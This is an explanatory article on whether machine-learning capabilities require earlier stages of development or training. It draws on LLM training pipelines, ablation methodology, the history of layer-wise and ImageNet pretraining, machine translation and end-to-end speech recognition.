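# Can AI Capabilities Be Reached by Skipping Stages of Development or Training?

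## What is a stage in machine learning, and what does skipping one mean?

Machine learning is the part of artificial intelligence in which a program gets its behaviour from data. In the older approach, the rule-based system, a person writes the program's behaviour as explicit rules, such as "if the message contains the word 'refund', show the refund form". Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. In September 2026 they included OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Both are large language models, which are trained on enormous amounts of text and produce text piece by piece.

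Many engineers believe that nobody can go straight from rule-based systems to frontier models. On this view, machine learning has stages, and a developer who skips some will fail or have to go back for them.

Sources that describe stages in machine learning make different kinds of claims about them. Daily Dose of DS's *Phases of ML Modeling*, a newsletter post for engineers, says that most machine-learning systems "don't jump straight to deep learning" and that a team should begin with a rule and add complexity only when something justifies it. Built In's *How to Bootstrap an Intelligent Software Model With Very Little Data* likewise tells firms to start with an expert system, a rule-based program that imitates a human specialist, and to move on as data comes in. This is advice about risk and money, and a firm could ignore it and still succeed. WeAreBrain's *How to know which AI layer your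 organisation is actually ready*, a consultancy's blog post, makes a claim about history instead, with "each layer making possible what came next". Burbank's *From Gall’s Law to Gaul’s Law* goes further and applies to machine learning the writer John Gall's maxim that every complex system that works evolved from a simple system that worked. If the maxim is true, nobody can skip the simple system, whatever their budget.

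In all these versions, a stage is a step that normally comes before a capability and that the capability supposedly requires. Anyone can check whether a step normally comes first by looking at what developers do, but it is harder to check whether the capability requires it, because a customary step looks the same as a necessary one until somebody tries skipping it.

### Four kinds of stage

Sometimes a stage is a generation of methods. The earliest spam filters, for example, used hand-written lists of forbidden phrases. Statistical filters came next and counted how often each word appeared in junk and in wanted mail. A deep network, which is a model with many layers of adjustable numbers, can learn which features of the raw text matter. Developers often combine it with end-to-end learning, which means training one model to go from raw input to final output without separately built parts.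 Today a user can ask a large language model whether a message is spam. *Rich Sutton's bitter lesson of AI*, a blog post on an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, summarizes the pattern: with enough data, and other things being equal, statistical analysis "will beat out rule-based systems". But a later method can outperform an earlier one without depending on it, and the claim about stages requires dependence.

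A stage can also be a step in training one model. Developers usually train a language model to imitate example answers before they reward it for good answers of its own. The claim that imitation has to come first is about a single training run, so the history of spam filters is not evidence for or against it.

A stage can also be a point in the order in which a network picks up skills, an order that may emerge without anyone planning it. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) study tasks they built by chaining simpler operations together, so they know each task's parts. For example, turning "run" into "RUNNING" requires forming the gerund and putting it in capitals. They count a skill as learned when the model's accuracy first passes a fixed threshold. Copying text comes early in training, and multistep arithmetic comes late. A developer cannot remove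 this kind of stage from a training schedule. Skipping it would mean that the network acquired the combined skill without ever having the skills that make it up.

Finally, a stage can be a whole earlier or smaller model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Allen Institute for AI worked out the recipe for its Olmo 3 models on versions with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) or fewer, then applied it to one with 32 billion. Similarly, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek reused one training technique from DeepSeek-V3 unchanged because it had already been validated in that older model.

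Evidence about one kind of stage does not necessarily apply to another. For example, a proof that networks must learn gerunds before capitalised gerunds would not show whether the field ever needed its lists of forbidden phrases.

### What training does to a network

A network's parameters, also called its weights, start out as random numbers. The developer chooses a loss, written J, which is a number that is high when the network's output is bad. The gradient of the loss points in the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise it fastest. Gradient descent moves the weights the other way:

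$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta \nabla J(\theta_k)$$

Here θ stands for all the weights together, k counts the updates, and η, the learning rate, scales the size of each update. Each update depends only on the slope at the current weights, so where a run starts can affect where it ends, which is why the order of training might matter.

*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) describes language model training as a sequence of phases. Each phase has a dataset and an objective, and starts from the weights the previous phase produced. On this description, skipping a phase means starting the next one from the weights that the skipped phase would have started from.

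A curriculum is a deliberate ordering of the training material, usually from easy to hard. Liu, Neubig and Xiong point out that many researchers have come to use the word more broadly, for any strategic ordering of data. In that broader sense, the whole sequence of training phases is a curriculum.

### The standard pipeline

Instella-MoE, an open model from the chip maker AMD, is a convenient example because its developers published the data and weights for every step. It is small by frontier standards, with 16 billion parameters, of which 2.8 billion are active for any one token (a word or a fragment of one). The numbers below come from *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026).

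| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Random weights; 7.1 trillion tokens of web text, mathematics, code and science | A model that continues text |
| Mid-training | About 100 billion tokens, chosen for science, mathematics, code and reasoning | The same kind of model, sharper in those subjects |
| Long-context extension | About 214 billion tokens: long documents, then mathematics and code | A model that can take in some 64,000 tokens at once, up from 4,000 |
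| Supervised fine-tuning | About 2.9 million example conversations | A model that answers requests and reasons before answering |
| Preference tuning | 150,000 pairs of a better and a worse answer | A model that leans towards the better sort |
| Reinforcement learning | 29,800 prompts with checkable instructions | A specialist in following instructions |
| Distillation | The model's own responses, with guidance from two teacher models | The finished model |

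In pretraining the model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) has the objective in its usual form, which training tries to make as large as possible:

$$J_{\text{PT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

Pretraining adjusts the model to give high probability to each token in the corpus, given the tokens before it. Gradient descent does this by minimizing the loss, which is the negative log of that probability summed over the corpus. By the end of Instella-MoE's pretraining, the average loss per token was roughly 1.7, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 18 per cent for the right token. Developers measure the size of such a run in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations. The usual rule of thumb, six operations per active parameter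 per token, puts this run near 10²³.

Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned a great deal but is awkward to use. It may well respond to a question with five more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a model as generally not yet suited to specific practical applications. Strictly, a base model has had only pretraining, but people use the term loosely, and the developers of Olmo 3 and Instella-MoE both apply it to a model that has also had mid-training.

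Mid-training has no standard definition. Most accounts agree that it falls between pretraining and the final steps of training and uses narrower, higher-quality data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its typical size as 100 to 500 billion tokens and treats "continued pretraining" and "annealing" as other names for it. Liu, Neubig and Xiong distinguish it from continued pretraining, which they say usually switches entirely to specialised data, whereas mid-training keeps some general text. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* says mid-training prepares the model for reinforcement learning rather than teaching it new knowledge, while *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) says it builds particular abilities such as mathematics and coding. A claim that a model skipped mid-training is therefore unclear without a definition of the term.

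Everything after that is post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the pretraining objective but applies it to example answers, raising the probability of each token in an answer given the request. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a report on a model for Indian languages, lists the skills SFT is meant to teach, including following requests, calling tools and arriving at a final answer. The examples now often contain a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Preference tuning then uses pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. Developers who train models for reasoning or agent work often skip this step, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' book on post-training.

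In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses instead of copying example answers, and each response receives a score, called the reward. Each round of Instella-MoE's RL training used 64 prompts with eight responses to each, and a program could check whether a response had followed its instructions. Both Instella-MoE and DeepSeek-V4 use group relative policy optimisation, which compares each response with the others in its group. In the simplest version, a response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

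If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect on the weights. This is why *What Broke & Why* says that reinforcement learning "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes". A model that succeeds once in a hundred tries will have at least one success in a group of eight only about 8 per cent of the time.

Pass@k captures this difference between what a model does reliably and what it does occasionally. It is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. *EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) uses pass@16, counting a problem as solved if any of sixteen sampled responses is correct. The gap between one attempt and several can be wide even for a frontier model. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model solves 88.0 per cent of the tasks on a reverse-engineering test in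 a single attempt and 99.2 per cent within four.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. In the basic form, the teacher writes answers and the student imitates them. Instella-MoE's last step uses a variant in which the student writes the answers. The teachers supply their own probabilities for each token, and the student is trained to match those more closely. DeepSeek used the same idea to build DeepSeek-V4. It trained separate experts for mathematics, coding and other fields, each with SFT and then RL, and distilled them all into a single model.

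The steps differ greatly in cost. The larger Olmo 3 model took about 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 processors, which comes to $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. Pretraining, mid-training and long-context extension took about 47 of those days, with mid-training taking about a day and a half. Post-training took the other nine, including repeated trial runs. With a budget like this, skipping a late step would save days of training, but most of the cost is in pretraining.

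Frontier laboratories disclose far less. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic mentions training on a mix of internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. It also mentions pretraining and then post-training, but gives no sizes or list of steps. So most of what outsiders can learn about individual training steps comes from open models.

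The stages in the table also overlap more than they appear to. Instella-MoE's pretraining corpus includes material in the style of SFT examples, and the Olmo 3 team deliberately put instructions and reasoning traces into mid-training. A developer who drops the SFT step from a recipe like that still trains the model on some of the same kind of data.

### Skipping and inheriting

A shop could replace its website's rule-based chatbot with GPT-6 Astra, rented through OpenAI's programming interface at $10 per million tokens sent and $50 per million received. An enquiry of 1,000 tokens with a 300-token reply would cost two and a half cents. The shop would move from hand-written rules to a frontier model in perhaps an afternoon without training anything, because someone else had already run every stage of the model's training.

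Skipping a stage means reaching the capability without running the stage or using anything it produced. Inheriting a stage, as the shop does, means using its products, such as labels, data, trained weights or know-how, after someone else has run it or after running it for an earlier system.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the European Union's AI Act, describes the model as neither a modification nor a fine-tune of a prior one, which means no older weights went into it. But OpenAI also lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the models that generated synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra's training. Instella-MoE's developers also trained "entirely from scratch" in the sense that they started from random weights, but they took their tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) from DeepSeek-V3, much of their later training data from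 Olmo 3, and their preference pairs from answers by two of Alibaba's Qwen models. Many other firms and laboratories build more directly on other people's models.

Even hand-written rules can shape the model that replaces them. *The First Rule of Machine Learning*, a practitioner's essay, recommends machine learning once there are so many rules (195 in its example) that they are impossible to update without breaking something. It adds that the old rules can serve as labelling functions, which attach labels to raw examples. If the shop had used its chatbot's rules to label past enquiries and trained a network on the result, the network would have depended on the rule-based stage. If the shop had instead trained the network on enquiries that staff sorted by hand without consulting the rules, the network might have skipped that stage.

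Know-how is the hardest kind of inheritance to rule out. Weights and datasets leave records, but an engineer who starts a company in 2026 will already know that predicting text on a huge scale works. The "nobody" in the original claim is also ambiguous, because it may or may not include a developer's suppliers. The shop reached a frontier model without running any stage itself, but if we include its suppliers and their suppliers, the example no longer shows that any stage was skipped.

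## What would show that a stage is necessary, or that it is not?

The claim that nobody can skip a stage covers every possible attempt, so one clean success refutes it. Failures cannot prove it, because each one rules out only one recipe, tried with one team's code and budget. They are still evidence, and fifty serious failures by different methods would be a good reason to doubt that the next attempt will work.

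### Four strengths of claim

People who call a stage necessary may mean any of these, from the strongest claim to the weakest:

- No learner of any kind can reach the capability without the stage.
- A given learning method, such as gradient descent from random weights, cannot reach it without the stage.
- Nobody can reach it without the stage on a given budget of compute, data or time.
- Reaching it without the stage merely costs more.

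A training stage is rarely necessary for every learner. A trained network is a list of numbers, and a different procedure could in principle arrive at the same list. The exception is a stage that is the only source of information the capability requires. For example, if all of a model's French text is in its mid-training data, no learner can learn French from the rest of the data.

Claims that a stage is necessary for a particular method are more plausible. For example, reinforcement learning gains nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails. Mathematical proofs show that a method fails on some artificial tasks without intermediate steps. For other tasks, the evidence that a method cannot succeed comes from failed attempts. Claims that a stage is necessary on a given budget can become outdated, since a training run that nobody could afford in one decade may be cheap in the next.

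All but the claim about every learner can be put in terms of compute. Hold the data fixed. Let C_with(s) be the least compute with which a method reaches a score s using the stage, including the stage's own compute, and let C_without(s) be the least compute with which it reaches s otherwise. Then the ratio

$$r(s) = \frac{C_{\text{without}}(s)}{C_{\text{with}}(s)}$$

measures what the stage is worth. If r is 1 or less, the stage saves nothing. If r is 2, it halves the cost. A developer with budget B needs the stage when B is at least C_with but less than C_without. If C_without is infinite, the method cannot do without the stage at all, but no experiment can measure an infinite cost. It can only show that C_without is larger than the largest run anyone has tried.

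### A fair test

To compare training with and without a stage fairly, a tester gives the compute that the removed stage used to the remaining steps. The version without the stage also needs its own hyperparameter tuning. Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. They usually come from recipes that include the stage, and other values may work better without it. The tester repeats the comparison at several model sizes and compute budgets, and with several random seeds, which determine a run's starting weights and the order of its data. The tester must also check that nothing the stage produced has reached the other version by another route.

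Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, ran much of this test on a stage that other researchers had proposed adding before pretraining on ordinary text. The stage trains a model on synthetic data, such as long strings of correctly matched brackets. Stern and colleagues fixed the total budget and spent between 0 and 10% of it on this stage and the rest on text. In most of these comparisons, they searched for the best model size separately for each method and budget. The stage never produced a model that predicted held-out text better than one trained on text alone.

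Stern and colleagues reproduced one of the gains that earlier experiments had found from the stage, a 5.4 per cent improvement in perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. They then changed the random distribution from which they drew the initial numbers representing each token. The versions with and without the stage both improved, but the one without it improved more, and the gap closed. The original gain had depended on poor initial numbers in the version without the stage.

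Research on optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into weight updates, shows how much tuning can matter. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that tuning just the learning rate in a widely copied recipe could make training up to twice as fast for a model with 100 million parameters. Researchers had claimed speedups of that size for many new optimizers over the same kind of baseline. Against a well-tuned baseline, the best of them were 1.4 times as fast in small models and only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. Rankings could also change during a run, so comparing optimizers before the end could give the wrong ranking.

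Even careful tuning may not show whether a stage is necessary, because the best settings can change with model size. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports a steady speedup of about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, provided that two settings, learning rate and weight decay, are adjusted for model size according to the right rules. With the wrong rules, performance got much worse as the models grew. If a stage seems to matter more or less in larger models, the cause could be the way the testers carried their settings from small models to large ones.

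A clean result might look like this example, in which the numbers are invented. A team trains a model with and without some stage at four budgets. Each score is the average of five seeds, whose individual scores differ by about one point.

| Total compute (invented units) | Score with the stage | Score without the stage |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 62 | 54 |
| 100 | 70 | 62 |
| 200 | 77 | 70 |
| 400 | 83 | 77 |

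The version without the stage reaches 70 at 200 units, twice the compute that the other version needed, so r(70) is 2. The stage halves the compute needed for that score but is not necessary. A team that stopped at 100 units, where the version without the stage is eight points behind, might well have called it necessary. The ratio is also 2 at scores of 62 and 77, so the advantage is constant over this range. A team with only 150 units would still need the stage to score 70. If the scores in the right-hand column had levelled off at 66 however much compute the team added, the team would have reason to suspect that its method could not reach 70 without the stage, though a different recipe might still reach it.

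### What spoils real cases

Published cases seldom come from tests this careful. Often the recipe with the stage has been refined for years and the version without it is a first attempt, so its failure may show only that the implementation was immature. Small-scale results can also mislead. When Stern and colleagues gave their synthetic stage extra compute, instead of taking it from the text budget, the stage did help models trained on 50 million or 100 million tokens of text, but the advantage was gone by a billion tokens.

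Conversely, hidden inheritance makes a necessary stage look unnecessary. For example, a base model whose pretraining data included a benchmark's questions may seem to do well without any later training. Checking for this requires tracing where the data, labels and weights came from.

Selective reporting can make a stage look either unnecessary or necessary. A laboratory may announce the one run in which skipping a stage worked and omit the nine in which it failed. A consultant may collect only clients who skipped a stage and regretted it. Sometimes a whole field leaves out its failures. Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues write in *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks* that networks with many layers had generally performed no better, and often worse, than those with one or two hidden layers, but that researchers had published little about this because it was a negative result.

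An observer can also easily define the stage after the outcome is known, so that no outcome counts against the claim that the stage is necessary. If a firm replaces its rules with a language model and the project fails, the observer can always find something the firm skipped, such as "data maturity". If the project succeeds, the observer can say the firm went through the stage quickly. To prevent this, whoever tests the claim can write down, before the attempt, what would count as going through the stage and what would count as success.

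### Layer-by-layer pretraining

Researchers have thoroughly tested whether a stage is necessary in at least two cases. Both stages are steps in training a single model, and neither case involves a language model. "Pretraining" here has the older, broader meaning of any training that prepares the weights for the main task.

Before 2006, most researchers believed that networks with many layers were too hard to train. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute the gradient, works backwards from the output. At each layer it multiplies the signal by the slope of the activation function, which each unit applies to its total input. The S-shaped sigmoid function, then in common use, has a slope of at most 1/4. Over five layers, these slopes alone shrink the signal by a factor of at least 4⁵ = 1,024, so the layers nearest the input may barely learn.

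Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, trained the network one layer at a time instead. Their building block had visible units, which held an image, and hidden units, which learned to respond to patterns in it. In simplified form, its learning rule was:

$$\Delta w_{ij} \propto \langle v_i h_j \rangle_{\text{data}} - \langle v_i h_j \rangle_{\text{reconstruction}}$$

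Here w is the weight between visible unit i and hidden unit j, and the angle brackets show how often both units are on together. The first term comes from real images and the second from images the network reconstructs from its hidden units. Learning stops when the two terms match. The method then freezes the layer, trains the next one on its hidden units' responses, and repeats. These steps don't require backpropagation through the whole stack. A slower procedure then adjusts all the layers together.

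On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a network with three hidden layers trained in this way got 1.25 per cent of the 10,000 test digits wrong. The best networks trained by ordinary backpropagation, without tailoring to the task, got 1.5 per cent wrong. Bengio and colleagues then directly compared networks with and without the pretraining stage. With three hidden layers, the error was 1.2 per cent with pretraining and 2.4 per cent without it. A network with one hidden layer and no pretraining got 1.9 per cent wrong, so adding layers without pretraining made the results worse.

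Oddly, the deep network without pretraining made almost no errors on the digits it had trained on. Bengio and colleagues suspected that its top layers were fitting those digits on their own while the lower layers contributed little. To test this, they shrank the top hidden layer to 20 units. Training error rose to 0.59 per cent without pretraining but stayed at zero with it. The evidence that deep networks needed pretraining looked good, and there was a plausible explanation for why they needed it.

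In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) trained a network with five hidden layers and 12 million weights without layer-by-layer pretraining, using ordinary backpropagation from random weights. They kept deforming the training images slightly, so the network rarely received the same one twice. It misclassified 0.35 per cent of the test digits, against 0.39 per cent for the previous record, which had used pretraining. The run took 114.5 hours on a graphics card, which did the main computations about 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor. On the processor it would have taken roughly six months. The claim that deep networks need pretraining may therefore have been close to true in 2006, given the computing power available, even though backpropagation itself did not require it.

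Better components also replaced part of what the pretraining stage had done. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) lists carefully scaled random starting weights and improved optimization methods among them. Another was the rectifier, an activation function that outputs max(0, x). Its slope is 1 whenever the unit is on, so it does not shrink the error signal passing back through it. In *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (2011), Glorot, Bordes and Bengio compared rectifier networks with and without pretraining on four sets of images. On NORB, a set of pictures of toys with about 233,000 training examples, the error was 16.46 per cent with pretraining and 16.40 per cent without it. On MNIST, with 50,000 training examples, pretraining still helped a little, lowering the error from 1.43 to 1.20 per cent. Pretraining helped more on both sets when the networks used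 the older tanh function, a relative of the sigmoid. Tóth's *Phone Recognition with Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* likewise reports that rectifier networks without pretraining matched the accuracy of pretrained networks in speech recognition.

The stage remained useful for a time after it stopped being necessary. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* reviews several results in which it still made training easier and improved accuracy on new data. Later, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) wrote in *Nature* that it had turned out to be "only needed for small data sets".

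Researchers trained the networks of 2010 and 2011 without weights from the stage, but the stage may have given them the confidence to try. *Representation Learning* (2012) raises the question of why nobody had found earlier that training for long enough could work. Slow computers were part of the reason, and another part may be that few people would spend months training a kind of network they expected to fail. In his Nobel lecture, *Boltzmann Machines*, Hinton (2024) called the building blocks of his method "historical enzymes" because they led the field from thinking that deep networks would never work to seeing that they could, and then were no longer needed. Experiments on networks can't test this claim because it is about what researchers believed.

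### Training detectors from scratch

An object detector draws a box around each object in an image and names it. For years, researchers trained detectors in two stages. They first trained a network to classify photographs from ImageNet, whose standard training set has 1.28 million labelled images, and then fine-tuned it on a smaller set of images with boxes. *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2018) skipped the first stage and trained detectors from random weights on COCO, which has about 118,000 training images. It scored them by average precision (AP), which measures how well a detector finds objects and places boxes on a scale from 0 to 100.

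After 180,000 updates, a common length for fine-tuning, their standard detector scored 36.8 when trained from scratch and 40.3 with pretraining. After 540,000 updates, the scores were 41.3 from scratch and 41.1 with pretraining. The detector trained from scratch caught up even though its other hyperparameters came from a recipe for pretrained networks. The result was similar for a much larger detector, which scored 50.9 from scratch and 50.3 with pretraining.

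Training from scratch takes three times as many updates as fine-tuning, but pretraining uses compute too. One hundred passes through ImageNet at its usual resolution process about 6.4 trillion pixels, and the 180,000 updates of fine-tuning add about 3 trillion. Training from scratch for 540,000 updates processes about 9.1 trillion. By this rough measure the totals are nearly equal, and the version trained from scratch scores a point higher, at 41.3 against 40.3. The ImageNet stage therefore saves little or no compute here for a developer who runs every step. A developer who downloads pretrained weights saves about two thirds of the updates, because somebody else has already done the pretraining.

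Batch normalization had also hindered earlier attempts at training from scratch. Many networks used it to rescale a layer's signals by their averages over the images in a batch. Detectors take large images, so only a few fit in memory, and averages over so few are unreliable. A pretrained detector can reuse the averages from its pretraining, but one that starts from random weights has none. He and colleagues switched both kinds of detector to forms of normalization that work with small batches. Without that change, a failure caused by normalization could have been mistaken for proof that detectors need ImageNet pretraining.

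Their detectors still depended on ImageNet indirectly, because researchers had developed the underlying network designs by testing them on it. The detectors used no ImageNet weights or labels, however. The experiment therefore shows only that a detector can do without the ImageNet training step.

It also shows where that stops being true. He and colleagues repeated the comparison with fewer and fewer COCO images, each time using hyperparameters that suited the pretrained version:

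| Training images | AP with ImageNet pretraining | AP from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| 3,500 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.5 |

With 1,000 images, they also tuned the version trained from scratch separately, which raised its score to 5.4, still far behind. Somewhere between 10,000 and 3,500 images, the step stopped being only a way to save time, and nothing they tried could replace it.

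The number of labelled objects may be a better measure of a detector's training data than the number of images. On PASCAL VOC, another detection set, the model trained from scratch reached 77.6, against 82.7 with pretraining, and never caught up despite having 15,000 training images. Kaiming He and colleagues suspect the cause is that VOC has fewer objects per image, about 2.3 against about 7 in COCO. That would give VOC about 35,000 labelled objects. On COCO, the model trained from scratch matched the pretrained one when it had 10,000 images, with about 70,000 objects, but fell behind when it had 3,500 images, with about 25,000 objects. These figures are consistent with their explanation.

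More compute would probably not have fixed the smallest runs. With 1,000 images, the detector trained from scratch eventually fitted its training images as well as the pretrained one did, but it did much worse on new images. It lacked information about what objects look like, which the pretrained detector had got from ImageNet.

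## Have systems moved from hand-written rules to end-to-end learning in one step?

The stages here are generations of methods: hand-written rules, statistical models and end-to-end networks. Translation and speech recognition went through all three, so neither field's history can show whether researchers could have skipped statistical models. But developers adding a new language or starting a new company do not have to repeat that history, and some have begun with end-to-end learning.

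### Machine translation

From the 1950s, linguists built translators out of bilingual dictionaries and hand-written grammar rules. The next generation was statistical. To translate a foreign sentence f, the program searched for the English sentence e with the highest value of

$$P(e)\,P(f \mid e)$$

The first factor is how likely e is as English, which the developers estimated from large amounts of English text. The second is how likely f is as a translation of e, which they estimated from sentences paired with human translations. Phrase-based systems, the leading kind from about 2003, stored the second factor as a table of short word sequences and their translations, such as "the house" for the German "das Haus", with a probability for each pair. A neural translator instead uses one network, with no such table, to take in f and produce e token by token.

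In 2014 Sutskever, Vinyals and Le at Google trained a neural network from random weights to translate English into French. It scored 34.8 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100, while a phrase-based system scored 33.3. In 2016 Google reported that human judges found 60 per cent fewer errors on average in its neural translator's output than in that of its phrase-based system, which it began to replace. A network could therefore learn to translate without a phrase table if it had plenty of paired sentences to train on.

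Early neural translation systems did much worse than phrase-based statistical ones when they had few paired sentences to learn from. Koehn and Knowles (2017) compared the two methods on English and Spanish with varying amounts of data. With about 400,000 words of training text, the phrase-based system scored 16.4 and the neural one 1.6. The neural system was ahead at 24 million words. Sennrich and Zhang (2019) found that much of the gap came from settings that suited large datasets. With a smaller vocabulary and other changes, neural systems overtook phrase-based ones with far less data than Koehn and Knowles had reported. The 2017 gap was therefore largely due to an immature neural method, and it did not show that small languages needed the statistical stage.

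Some languages have no usable sentences paired with translations. In *Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages*, Bapna, Caswell and colleagues (2022) describe how Google added 24 languages to Google Translate, which had never offered them by any method. One was Bhojpuri, which has about 51 million speakers. Of the 38 languages on which they tested their models, only Sorani Kurdish had any paired sentences in the training data.

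The team trained the model on two tasks at once. One was translation, using about 25 billion sentence pairs that covered 112 languages, including English. The other was filling in hidden parts of sentences in more than a thousand languages, which gave the model ordinary text in the new languages but no translations of it. The median language had only about 43,000 sentences of this text, whereas older systems often needed hundreds of thousands of paired sentences or more. In a second phase, the model translated some of the text itself, and the team added the results to its training data. The team then fine-tuned the model on 30 languages, and its translations were good enough to launch for 24 of them.

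The results depended heavily on whether the new language was related to one of the 112. The scores below are in ChrF, which measures overlap in short strings of characters, again from 0 to 100.

| Language | Relatives with paired sentences | Into English | From English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhojpuri | Hindi and others | 60.5 | 41.4 |
| Goan Konkani | Marathi | 57.5 | 40.0 |
| Quechua | Few or none | 35.3 | 36.1 |
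| K'iche' | Few or none | 29.2 | 23.5 |

The model needed Konkani text to translate into Goan Konkani, a language spoken on India's west coast, but hardly needed it to translate from Konkani. An earlier version, trained on Marathi but not on Konkani, scored 53.3 when translating Konkani into English, probably because the two languages are similar. In the other direction it scored 0.9. When the team added text in Konkani and about 800 other languages, the scores rose to 55.5 and 39.1.

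Ordinary text can replace paired sentences even when pairs are available. *Towards the Next 1000 Languages in Multilingual Machine Translation* (2022) reports that a model trained without paired sentences for a widely used language could reach similar quality with three to four times as many unpaired ones, though it still learned from pairs in other languages.

Later systems extended this approach. In 2024 Google added another 110 languages with the help of PaLM 2, a large language model. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta system, built on the language model Llama 3, that translates from 1,600 languages and into about 1,200 with more than trivial quality. By the paper's measure, the number of languages that models understand sufficiently well rose from about 200 to over 400. Writing in rare languages remains harder than understanding them.

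Google wrote no grammar rules and built no phrase tables for its 24 languages, but it may have relied indirectly on statistical translation. Its sentence pairs came from the web, and one of the web-mining methods that Bapna and colleagues cite, published by Google in 2010, used an existing statistical translator to find pages that were translations of each other. If that method supplied some of the pairs, translation for the new languages depended on older statistical translators for other languages. Even then, people had written the text, and a different method could have matched the pages.

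Machine translation for Northern Sámi went from rules to a neural network with no phrase-based translator in between, but the network learned from the rule-based translator's output. *North Sámi to Finnish rule-based machine translation system* (Johnson, Pirinen and colleagues, 2017) describes the translator, which was built by hand. When Aulamo, Virpioja and colleagues wanted to train a network for the opposite direction, they could find only about 30,000 sentence pairs (*Boosting Neural Machine Translation from Finnish to Northern Sámi with Rule-Based Backtranslation*, 2021). They had much more text in Sámi alone, so they translated it into Finnish with the rule-based system and trained the network on the resulting pairs, in which only the Finnish was machine-made. Longer training has since improved the neural baseline by nearly 8 BLEU points, so the early comparisons exaggerated how much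 the rules contributed, but the better models still use the rule-based translator's output.

### Speech recognition

Some speech recognisers of the 1970s relied on hand-written rules about sounds and grammar. The statistical systems that replaced them used hidden Markov models. These models treat speech as a sequence of unobserved states, roughly pieces of sounds, each of which produces a short slice of audio with some probability. A full recogniser also had a pronunciation dictionary, often written by hand, and a language model that estimated which word sequences were likely.

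Deep learning entered this pipeline one part at a time. According to *Recent Advances in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (2021), the "hybrid" systems of the early 2010s used a deep network to score the sounds and kept the other components. To train that network, engineers needed a label for every slice of audio, typically a hundredth of a second long. They got the labels by running a recogniser from the previous generation, which worked out where each sound in a transcript began and ended.

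End-to-end training avoids the need for such labels. One widely used method, connectionist temporal classification, adds up the probabilities of every possible alignment:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{a \in A(y)} \prod_t P(a_t \mid x)$$

Here x is the audio and y is the transcript. An alignment a assigns a letter or a blank to each slice t of the audio, and A(y) is the set of all alignments that give y after the program merges repeated letters and deletes blanks. With four slices, seven alignments spell "cat", including "ccat" and "ca–t", where the dash is a blank. Training raises the total probability of the alignments for the right transcript, so nobody has to label which slice belongs to which letter.

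Graves and Jaitly tried end-to-end speech recognition in 2014 on recordings of people reading from the *Wall Street Journal*. The network alone had a word error rate of 27.3 per cent, counting wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken. Adding a separate language model reduced the rate to 8.2 per cent. In 2015 a Google end-to-end system, Listen, Attend and Spell, reached 10.3 per cent on voice searches with a language model, while Google's best hybrid system reached 8.0 per cent.

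Two years later, an end-to-end system had overtaken a conventional one. *State-of-the-art Speech Recognition With Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2017) describes how a Google team cut the error rate of an end-to-end system on voice search from 9.2 to 5.6 per cent, compared with 6.7 per cent for their conventional system. They changed the network's structure and training, and added a second pass in which a language model rescored the candidate transcripts. None of these changes required alignments from an older recogniser. The first version's higher error rate would have looked like evidence that the conventional pipeline was necessary, but its causes were ones the developers could fix.

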